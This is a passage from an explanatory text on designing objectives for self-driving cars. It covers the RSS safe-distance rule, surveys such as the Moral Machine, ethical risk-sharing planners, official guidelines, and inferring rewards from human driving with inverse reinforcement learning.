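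During the response time, the rear car covers *vρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *aρ*. A vehicle that brakes steadily from a given speed needs that speed squared, divided by twice its braking, to stop. The rear car therefore needs another (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b*, and the front car stops after *u*²/2*B*. Because the rear car brakes less hard, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped, so the two cars need to start at least this far apart:

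gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

(If the result is negative, the required gap is 0.)

Two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its hardest. The rear car takes 1 second to respond and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time, so it travels 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it travels another 22²/8 = 60.5 metres before stopping. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the gap needed to avoid a collision is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead, its braking distance falls to 40.3 metres and the gap to 36.3.

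When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response" under RSS. It may not accelerate harder than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse. They argue that there would be no accidents if every driver followed the full set of rules.

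The rule also avoids the conflicts that other constraints can create. Each nearby car sets an upper limit on acceleration, so the controller satisfies them all by staying within the lowest. If RSS also required a front car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car with a braking vehicle ahead could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### The parameters are choices about risk

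Nothing in the proof fixes the values of *ρ*, *a*, *b* and *B*. At 20 metres per second and with the same acceleration, the required gap varies widely:

| Response time | Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's hardest braking (m/s²) | Required gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 | 8 | 56.5 m | 2.8 |
| 1 s | 6 | 8 | 36.3 m | 1.8 |
| 0.5 s | 6 | 8 | 22.0 m | 1.1 |
| 1 s | 4 | 6 | 48.2 m | 2.4 |
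| 1 s | 4 | No limit | 81.5 m | 4.1 |

The last row shows the case where the car in front can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally. Choosing any lower value of *B* allows more traffic, but it means accepting the collisions that will happen when someone brakes harder than assumed.

The rear car's own braking involves a similar bet. Suppose the car keeps a distance of 36.3 metres because its designers assumed it could brake at 6 m/s², but on a wet road it manages only 4 m/s². In the worst case that the formula covers, it hits the stopped car in front at 12.7 metres per second, or about 46 km/h. If every car instead keeps the 56.5 metres needed for braking at 4 m/s², and cars are 5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour, compared with 1,740 at the shorter distance. Somebody therefore has to decide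 how many wet-day collisions to accept in exchange for more cars an hour, which is the same kind of trade that a weight in an objective sets. RSS expresses this choice as a braking rate, which makes it easier to inspect but harder to recognise as a trade.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the values, because these values determine what drivers may assume about one another. They would allow different values for wet or icy roads, and a higher assumed braking rate for automated cars than for human drivers. The British draft sets no such values.

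RSS also gives no way to choose between safe actions. A car that stays in its garage satisfies every rule, so the designer still needs a cost function for progress and comfort. A safe distance like the one in RSS can itself serve as a cost, as in the junction reward by Abouelazm and colleagues.

### Tests and criticisms

Other researchers have checked the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to confirm that the car-following rule prevents collisions and is optimal along the lane. It also turned the verified model into code for simulated cars, so that a failure in simulation could expose a fault in the model. These checks show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but they don't test the assumption that real drivers brake no harder than 8 metres per second squared.

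Researchers need recordings of traffic to learn how people drive. The bibliography of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the RSS model, lists one study that calibrated RSS on naturalistic driving data and another that applied it to pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA, the American road safety agency. Designers can learn from calibration what gaps people keep and how hard they brake, but these habits are evidence about custom, and a regulator may want cars to do better.

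*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. The paper also objects that Mobileye wrote the rules as equations of motion without putting them into logical form, so nobody could derive their consequences. It supplies a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions.

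Blame is harder to assign than the rules suggest. RSS assigns it by finding the moment when a situation became dangerous and checking who failed to respond properly after it. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) notes that when cars receive information with a delay, the two cars in an accident can have different such moments, and that it isn't obvious that every accident has one. The paper gives a version of the definitions that accounts for the delays, along with a theorem that a car following the policy won't be held responsible.

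D'Amato and colleagues object that RSS requires a considerably longer following distance than the legal duty of care does, because RSS is designed to guarantee that no collision happens. Most people would consider a driver who leaves 36 metres at 72 km/h careful, but under the stricter of the two braking assumptions RSS requires 56.5 metres. In dense traffic, other cars can merge into a gap that long, and each time one does, the car following RSS has to drop back to restore it.

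## Whose interests count, and who bears the risk

The longer gap that RSS requires protects the people in both cars but delays the passenger and the drivers further back. Most of what a car does in traffic similarly helps some people and disadvantages others. The duty of care protects all of them but doesn't specify how much of one person's safety or time the car should give up for another's.

On a morning drive to a railway station, the stakeholders (anyone whose interests the car's behaviour affects) include:

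| Stakeholder | What they want from the car | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | To arrive unhurt and on time | Cyclists and pedestrians, if the car leaves them less room |
| Cyclist | Plenty of room and no sudden moves | The passenger and drivers behind, who wait |
| Pedestrian at a crossing | A car that slows early | The passenger and drivers behind |
| Oncoming driver | A car that stays on its own side | The cyclist, who gets less room |
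| Driver behind | A car that keeps moving | The cyclist and the pedestrian |
| Company running the car | Many paid trips and few claims | Whoever costs least to injure |

The passenger accepts some risk and gets a trip in return, while the cyclist gets only the risk. Himmelreich (2018) points out in *Never Mind the Trolley* that American damages depend on the income that a victim's dependants lose, which gives manufacturers a reason to make their cars drive more carefully in rich areas. Suppose an injury costs the manufacturer $2 million on average in a rich district and $1 million in a poorer one. A car that minimises the manufacturer's costs would accept twice the risk of injury in the poorer district to save the same amount of time. A single value of a statistical life for everybody would remove this difference only if the manufacturer used it.

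Arguments about whose interests should come first often mix two questions: what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid hitting somebody, and how it should distribute the small risks of ordinary driving among people. The first question has attracted far more public attention.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. Most questions described a car that could either kill pedestrians or save them by killing its own passenger.

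| Study | People | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | What if the sacrifice saves only one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, from 1 to 100, if a family member rides with you? | 50 for the car that protects passengers, 19 for the one that minimises deaths |
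| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | 50 for its morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below the midpoint, even to save ten lives |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car, from 1 to 100, with and without such a law? | 21 with the law, 59 without |

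(The answers for buying and for points are medians.)

People therefore approved of self-sacrificing cars and wanted other people to have them, but preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers. Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to leave the sacrifice to others. A law is the usual remedy, but the respondents disliked the idea of one and said it would put them off buying a car at all. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the delay could cost more lives than the rule saves. If automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the sacrifice rule another 10, putting off their adoption by a single year would cancel a century of the rule's benefit. (These numbers are invented too.)

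The answers come from paid volunteers who were asked in 2015 to imagine buying such a car, when hardly anyone could have bought one. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between 21 and 59 may not last. The more important finding for a control objective is that the same people answer differently as citizens and as customers, so a designer who wants to follow public opinion has to choose which answers to use.

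### Forty million answers

Three of the same researchers helped to run a much larger study, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Its website showed visitors pictures of a car about to crash. The car could kill either of two groups, each of one to five characters, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. A session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of them drawn from about 26 million possible combinations. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

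The dilemmas varied nine things at once: whether the characters were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, men or women, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. To separate these influences, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often visitors spared characters with one attribute than those with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the pictures. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. If young and old characters had always faced each other, visitors would have spared the young in about three cases out of four.

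The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

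| Cluster | Examples | How its preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Between the other two on age |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

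People in individualistic countries cared more about how many lives were saved. Those in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Those in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

The visitors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues think the visitors resemble the internet users who will probably adopt automated cars first, and the researchers ask policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. The pictures also left out the uncertainty that makes real driving hard, because they presented every character's age and status, and every death, as certain.

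### Do the dilemmas matter?

These cases are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A rare event happens regularly in a large enough fleet, so some critics' objection that these cases almost never happen is weak. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so even one such case in every 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year. Bonnefon and colleagues add that a car's program will contain some rule for these situations whether or not they ever occur.

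Himmelreich agrees that rarity proves little but gives other reasons for thinking the dilemmas mislead. A true dilemma requires an unavoidable crash and a car that can still control whom it hits, and he doubts that the two often occur together. If the car's systems have failed, it probably lacks that control. If they work and the car is moving slowly, it has control, but hitting a wall may only injure the passenger while hitting the pedestrian may be fatal. At a speed that would kill the passenger too, the car may not have enough control left to determine whom it hits. He offers this as a worry rather than a proof because it depends on engineering facts he cannot settle.

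Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that the cases would be useful even if they never happened. The ideal gas law assumes particles that have no size and bounce perfectly, and although no real gas is like this, the law describes real gases well enough to be useful. In the same way, an invented dilemma can show which features of an action matter morally. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and an automated car could accelerate into him, killing him and saving the crowd. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake instead of hitting him, although more people will die. If he is right, an objective that counts only total harm is wrong, and its designer can learn this before any such crash happens.

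Himmelreich also objects that the dilemmas treat outcomes as known in advance, while a real car has only probabilities. Keeling answers that an expected score, like the one for a trip that may end in a crash, still requires a value for each outcome, and that dilemmas with known outcomes help to find those values.

This reply works for questions such as whether killing is worse than letting die, but less well for fairness. Suppose two ways of driving each carry a one in a million chance that somebody dies. One puts the whole risk on a cyclist, and the other splits it equally between the cyclist and the passenger. Either way, the outcome is one death or none, so a formula that values every life equally gives both the same score. Anyone who prefers the equal split cares about how the risk is shared, a preference that cannot show up in a picture where every death is certain. Keeling defines outcomes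 broadly enough to include facts about how they came about, so they could in principle include unfairness, but a designer would still need to know what a fair share of risk is.

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, shows that people who accept the usual answer to the trolley problem, that the bystander should divert the tram, need not want cars to apply it. He assumes that answer is right and still concludes that a car should not swerve around somebody in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. This is close to the rule of D'Amato and colleagues that a car may not breach its duty to one road user to resolve a conflict with another.

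### The helmeted motorcyclist

A rule for crashes can affect people who never crash. A car designed to minimise harm would choose to hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without. Patrick Lin, writing in *Autonomes Fahren*, a German book on automated driving, objects that such a car discourages riders from wearing helmets and penalises them for a responsible decision. He expects the same problem with cars that have a reputation for safety, whose buyers may not want to be the preferred target. In Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014), readers preferred to leave the choice between the motorcyclists to chance.

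Lin's objection concerns both incentives and fairness, and the part about incentives is probably weaker. Suppose, using invented figures, that a helmet cuts a rider's chance of dying in a crash from 10% to 6%, and that riders crash once in 100 years of riding. Wearing a helmet then lowers a rider's risk of death by 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 a year. Being the preferred target would cancel this benefit only if automated cars deliberately hit each helmeted rider 0.0004 / 0.06 = 0.0067 times a year, two thirds as often as riders crash for every other reason. Forced choices between two motorcyclists are surely much rarer than that, so a well-informed rider would still wear a helmet. The unfairness remains however rare these cases are, because the rider bears more risk of being hit as a result of taking care.

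The same unfairness can appear in ordinary driving, and much more often. If a car leaves less room for cyclists with helmets because they would be hurt less in a fall, those cyclists bear a little extra risk every time it passes.

### Sharing small risks

A car usually distributes risk through choices that look like driving style. A 2014 patent describes a car between a lorry and a small car that moves away from the lorry and closer to the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would be less serious. This makes the lorry driver slightly safer and the people in the small car slightly less safe, without anyone having asked them.

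Take a car passing a cyclist on a two-way road. In position A it keeps well away from the oncoming traffic and passes close to the cyclist. In position B it moves towards the centre line. One unit of risk is a one in 100 million chance of a serious injury:

| Position | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Highest individual risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to the cyclist | 2 | 6 | **8** | 6 | 4 |
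| B, near the centre line | 5 | 4 | 9 | **5** | **1** |

Minimising total risk favours A, while minimising the highest risk to any one person favours B, as does sharing risk as equally as possible. A is also better for the customer, so a car designed to serve only its customer would choose it too.

The choice hardly matters for one human driver. A driver who passes 1,000 cyclists a year would seriously injure one person about every 12,000 years in either position. But a fleet that makes 100 million passes a year injures two passengers and six cyclists a year if it always uses position A, and five passengers and four cyclists if it always uses position B. Himmelreich calls this the challenge of scale.

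None of the three rules is good enough alone. Minimising the total gives the cyclist less weight as the car fills up. With a second passenger, the totals are 10 for A and 14 for B, which strengthens the case for squeezing the cyclist. Equal sharing can make everybody worse off. For example, a third position that gives both people 6 units would be equal, but B is safer for both.

Minimising the highest risk ignores how many people are in danger. Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben that does this. For each manoeuvre, it finds the lowest chance of survival anyone would have, then picks the manoeuvre where that chance is highest. The idea comes from John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know which position they would occupy would choose the arrangement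 with the best worst outcome. Suppose a car can drive on, leaving ten pedestrians with a 75% chance of survival each, or hit a wall, leaving its passenger with 70%. The algorithm drives on because 75% is higher. Driving on would kill 2.5 people on average, compared with 0.3 for hitting the wall.

Combining the rules avoids the worst of these results but requires choosing weights again. If a car minimises the total plus *k* times the difference, A scores 8 + 4*k* and B scores 9 + *k*, so the car chooses B when *k* is above one third. Under social value orientation, it chooses B only if the angle is above 56 degrees, which means weighting the cyclist's risk more than one and a half times as heavily as the passenger's.

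### A planner that adds the principles together

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, put such a mixture into a working planner and published the code. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The harm is a number from 0 to 1, which they fitted to American crash data as the probability of a serious injury. It depends on the part of the vehicle that is hit, on whether the person has a vehicle around them, and on the sudden change of speed in the crash:

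change of speed for A = [mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)] × speed of A relative to B

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist from behind while travelling 5 metres per second faster, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. Because the harm formula uses these changes in speed, it assigns most of the harm to the cyclist before anyone has made an ethical choice. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age, sex and quality of life. They also don't rank death against a lifelong injury.

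Many times during a drive, the planner generates a set of possible paths and calculates the risk to every road user for each one. It rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk, provided a better one exists. If overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the limit, the car stays behind them. Among the remaining paths it picks the one with the lowest sum of risk, discomfort and delay, but if no path is acceptable it looks only at risk. The risk part has four terms:

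J(risk) = w₁ × J(total) + w₂ × J(equality) + w₃ × J(worst harm) − w₁ × J(responsibility)

- J(total) is the average risk over all road users.
- J(equality) is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- J(worst harm) is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- J(responsibility) adds up each person's risk multiplied by a number *r* between 0 and 1, which is higher for somebody who caused the danger.

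(The printed formula repeats J(total) in the last place, but the explanation around it makes clear that responsibility belongs there.)

The power γ can decide which position the planner chooses. Suppose the worst harm in position A is 0.6, to the cyclist, and in position B 0.7, to a passenger who meets an oncoming lorry. With equal weights, the first two terms favour B by 2.5 units, or 0.000000025. The third term favours A by 0.1 when γ is 1, which is four million times as much. The planner would choose A for γ up to 49 and B from 50 upwards. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced the power because the third term ignores probability, but they only require it to be at least 1, even though it acts as another weight and is much less visible than the others.

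The responsibility term gives less weight to people who break traffic rules, to heavy vehicles, and to drivers who had more room to avoid the crash, such as the rear driver in a rear-end collision. Geisslinger and colleagues hope it will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars that always stop, as Millard-Ball predicted they would. They keep *r* below 1 so that everyone retains some weight. In the printed formula, though, the total is averaged over road users while the responsibility term is summed. With five road users, anyone with *r* above 0.2 would count negatively in these two terms, so the car would gain by endangering them. Averaging both terms removes the problem and matches the paper's description.

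Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner, with equal weights, through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Since most risks were close to zero under all three, they looked at the 100 highest. The ethical planner gave the car's occupants about the same risk as the selfish one did, and gave other road users much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists, though these two groups still faced the most risk.

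The crash results were less clear. The ethical planner caused less harm than the selfish one to other road users overall, but about the same harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, which is why the test left out responsibility. The experiment shows that the planner lowers the quantity it minimises, as the car in CaRL did with its benchmark, but gives only weak evidence that fewer pedestrians would get hurt. A later paper, *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023), modifies the risk model and tries to improve the predictions it relies on.

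### What official bodies have ruled out

Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of 14 experts, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, to write guidelines for programming automated cars. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, and the cabinet adopted a plan to carry them out, according to Traffic Technology Today.

The commission put human life ahead of property and animals. It prohibited any distinction between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it held that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. It left open whether a car may be programmed to reduce the number of victims. A member of the commission said in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that such programming can be justified. Germany's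 constitutional court had ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save more people on the ground, but the member said that case is different because the people on the plane can be identified, while a general rule for cars reduces casualties before anyone knows who the victims will be.

The German ban on distinctions by age conflicts with public preferences in the Moral Machine, where sparing the young was one of the strongest. It also conflicts with minimising harm. A 70-year-old is about three times as likely to die in a given crash as a 20-year-old, so a car that used age to minimise deaths would more often spare the old. Awad and colleagues don't think governments must follow public preferences here, but they warn of a strong reaction the first time a car sacrifices a child.

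An expert group of the European Commission published 20 recommendations in 2020. Geisslinger and colleagues report that the group treated dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management and asked for shared ethical principles for managing risk. It wanted pedestrians and cyclists to have a level of protection similar to that of other road users. It also held that no single principle was enough for sharing risk, but did not specify how to weigh the principles against each other. The British draft safety principles of June 2026 are also general. They ask for care around people at higher risk but do not specify how much risk or delay a passenger should accept to provide it.

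### Why an average is not an answer

Geisslinger and colleagues want their weights to come from a social consensus and plan to ask people for their preferences. But the average of those preferences can be behaviour that nobody wants. Suppose half the public would have a car wait behind a cyclist on a narrow road, and the other half would have it cross the centre line and pass two metres away. Averaging the two would have the car pass one metre from the cyclist, which both halves would call dangerous.

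Averages also hide the differences between countries. A single weight on age, halfway between the Eastern and Southern clusters, would be too high for one and too low for the other. A government may also have good reason to reject some widely shared preferences. For example, visitors to the Moral Machine spared executives more often than homeless people, and a larger sample would only measure that preference more precisely.

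Himmelreich argues that the surveys ask for a moral judgement when the problem is political. Each respondent decides what the car should do as if nobody else had a say. A society that disagrees about this needs a procedure, such as legislation or a public inquiry, that people accept even when they lose the argument. The outcome will usually be a compromise.

Another way to avoid the average is to let each passenger choose. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues propose a menu of six ethical theories, from altruism to egoism, within limits set by law. They also describe an earlier proposal for an "ethical knob" that a passenger could turn to give more or less weight to their own life. Evidence from Bonnefon and colleagues suggests that many passengers would favour themselves, and a cyclist beside the car would have no control over the setting. Under the knob proposal, the law would limit how far it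 turns, so legislators would still have to decide how much a passenger's life may count against a cyclist's.

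## Learning the objective from people

Whoever limits that parameter or chooses a weight must put a number on a trade-off that drivers make every day without one. A driver behind a cyclist on a narrow road either waits or passes, and few could say how many seconds an extra half metre of room is worth to them. A designer might therefore infer the number from how people drive or from their opinions of a drive.

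Researchers do this in four main ways, and each rests on its own assumption:

| Method | What people supply | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recorded driving | The drivers did what the car should do, in situations like those it will meet |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded driving | Drivers pursue their own goals well, apart from one known kind of mistake |
| Learning from comparisons | Judgements of which of two drives is better | A single score explains all the judgements |
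| Inverse reward design | A reward that an engineer wrote | The reward works well on the roads the engineer had in mind |

### Copying drivers

With imitation, engineers don't have to write an objective. They train a policy to predict what a human driver did in each recorded situation, and the car does what the policy predicts. The policy learns the drivers' habits whether or not anyone would have chosen them, including the rolling stops and slight speeding that the British draft principles exclude from human comparison data.

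A policy trained to imitate recorded driving learns little about situations that drivers avoid. People rarely drift a metre from the lane centre, so the recordings contain few examples of anyone steering back from there. After a small error, the policy can end up there, make a larger error because it has few examples to follow, and drift further. In the CARLA test described earlier, the planner that imitated a set of hand-written rules scored lower than the rules did, though the rules also had advance warning of each hazard.

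Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that researchers prefer to learn a reward, rather than copy people's behavior, when the machine has to outperform people, work in new surroundings or be open to inspection. A policy copied from drivers on wide roads has no examples to follow on narrow ones, while a reward that weighs the space around the car against travel time applies to both.

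### From driving back to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to supply rewards for machines. They chose the reward under which the expert's behaviour scored better than every alternative by a margin. This treats each recorded choice as clearly the best one, which is awkward when drivers in the same position choose differently.

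Most later methods assume that people choose with some noise, and that the probability of an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. Cheap mistakes are then common and costly ones rare. Suppose drivers behind a cyclist can pass at once with a metre of room, or wait and pass with a metre and a half. When the wait is 4 seconds, 80 drivers in 100 wait, and when it is 10 seconds, 50 do. (The figures are invented.) If *a* is the value of the extra half metre and *b* the cost of each second, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the two scores:

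*a* − 4*b* = ln(80/20) = 1.39

*a* − 10*b* = ln(50/50) = 0

Solving these gives *b* = 0.23 and *a* = 2.3, so these drivers treat half a metre as worth 10 seconds, and no engineer had to choose that rate.

When there are many attributes, a program finds the weights step by step. As *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains, the program compares the total of each attribute in people's recorded choices with the total that its current weights predict. It raises an attribute's weight if the recorded total is higher than predicted, lowers the weight if the total is lower, and stops when the totals match.

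### Two drivers and a camera

A reward function may fit the recorded driving and still be wrong. Suppose two drivers each leave a cyclist 1.5 metres, one for fear of injuring the cyclist and the other for fear of a fine for passing too close. Either driver loses 10 points by waiting for enough room. By passing close, the first driver would lose 15 points to worry, and the second would face a 15% chance of a fine that feels like losing 100 points, which is also an expected loss of 15 points.

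| | Wait for room | Pass close, camera on the road | Pass close, no camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who fears injuring the cyclist | −10 | −15 | −15 |
| Driver who fears the fine | −10 | −15 | 0 |

Both drivers wait wherever there is a camera, so we could not tell them apart from a million recordings of such roads. On a road without a camera, the second driver squeezes past. A car that learned the second driver's reward would do the same wherever its map showed no camera.

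The learner's attributes may not include cameras. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can absorb whatever the model leaves out, such as people's beliefs or the constraints on them. In this case, the weight on passing distance would absorb drivers' fear of fines. The car would then give cyclists plenty of room, but how much would depend on how strictly the police enforced the law where researchers made the recordings.

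Recording people under different conditions helps, since a few drives on unwatched roads would tell the two drivers apart. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward can carry over to a new environment, even if the data never single out one true reward, when the environments it was learned from differ enough in how actions lead to consequences.

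Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. In the lane-keeping example, doubling every weight doesn't change which driving is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that behaviour determines a reward only up to potential-based shaping, however much data the learner has. Shaping of this kind adds extra reward without changing the best policy. But the theorem holds for one fixed set of road conditions. When ice changes where the same braking leaves the car, the extra reward may no longer cancel, and two rewards that fitted every recorded drive can recommend different driving.

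Adding a constant to the reward is also safe only in some cases. An extra point per second makes no difference if every drive lasts a minute, but if the drive ends on arrival, the extra point rewards the car for taking longer.

### Goals or mistakes

In these methods, the noise assumption determines which parts of a person's driving are attributed to goals and which to errors. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens without it. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, including any biases. They assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help.

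Any reward then fits any behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. Take a driver who gives cyclists 1.5 metres and sometimes misjudges a gap in traffic:

| Reading | The driver's reward | How the driver acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Short trips and unhurt cyclists | Mostly well, with some misjudged gaps |
| No goals | 0 for everything | Drives this way whatever the reward is |
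| No mistakes | 1 point for each thing the driver actually does | Always takes the action with the most points |
| Reversed | Long trips and hurt cyclists | Mostly picks the actions that serve it worst |

All four readings predict the same driving. But a car that maximised the "no goals" reward would have no preference between any two drives, one that maximised the "no mistakes" reward would copy the misjudged gaps, and one that maximised the reversed reward would aim for the cyclist.

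Scientists usually choose the simplest of several rival explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Every reading has to reproduce the driving, and the second and third need hardly any code beyond that, so their programs are among the shortest possible. The reversed reading is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so its program is only slightly longer. Occam's razor therefore cannot rule out the strange readings. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

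They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible reading is longer than the strange ones, and this is the weaker half of their case. A sensible reading has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, sometimes with their own earlier answers. But the sensible reading could be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, since the behaviour of a brain pursuing goals is itself complicated. The same argument would count against physics, because "the initial conditions were empty, and then everything happened as it did" fits every observation.

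That reply does not deal with the reversed reading, because program length is a poor guide to whether a driver is trying to raise or lower a total.

People seldom have this trouble with one another, and *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* concedes that the result looks highly theoretical for this reason. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to assumptions that people share about what others want and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not learn from observation alone. In a follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong adds that such assumptions may be short. For example, a small program could search a machine's code for the part that scores histories and the part that picks actions by those scores, and then read out the reward, however complicated. This program would find nothing in a human brain, but he hopes for a more complex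 version that works on people.

Assuming that people don't want to crash rules out the reversed reading of their driving. Ordinary cases are harder to interpret. A driver who passes 80 centimetres from a cyclist may be impatient, or may have misjudged the width of the car. A car that infers impatience will pass that close on purpose, while one that infers a misjudgement will leave the larger gap the driver intended.

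### How wrong the inferred number can be

No model of human error is exact, so it matters how much errors in the model distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small, deliberately constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. They checked this with simulated and human data.

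In the cyclist example, overlooking inattentive drivers may or may not do much harm. Suppose 10 drivers in every 100 never notice the cyclist and pass close however long the wait is. Allowing for them raises the value of the half metre from 10 seconds to 10.7, so overlooking them does little harm.

If the researchers had recorded only waits of 4 and 5 seconds, and 80 and 78 drivers in 100 had waited, the same method would give 15.5 seconds. If two more drivers in the second group had waited because there was a police car behind them, the two shares would be equal. The estimate would then imply that drivers don't mind waiting and that half a metre is worth any delay. When the recorded streets are similar, a few drivers can change the result this much.

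Drivers also pay attention to some things and neglect others. Someone watching an oncoming lorry may brake roughly, and a program could wrongly infer that this person doesn't mind a rough ride. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes that the robot identify which attributes the person may have neglected in the first demonstrations and ask for new demonstrations in which the person pays attention to them. When it learns from the new demonstrations, the robot assumes that the person was careful about those attributes and careless about the rest.

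### How people drive and how they want to be driven

People may not want to ride in a car that drives exactly as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of it in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's, and their own. Nobody told them that one style was theirs, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that they would not recognise it.

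Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own, as measured by features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through a turn. Depending on which of the four driving tasks they were judging, 80% to 93% chose the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was.

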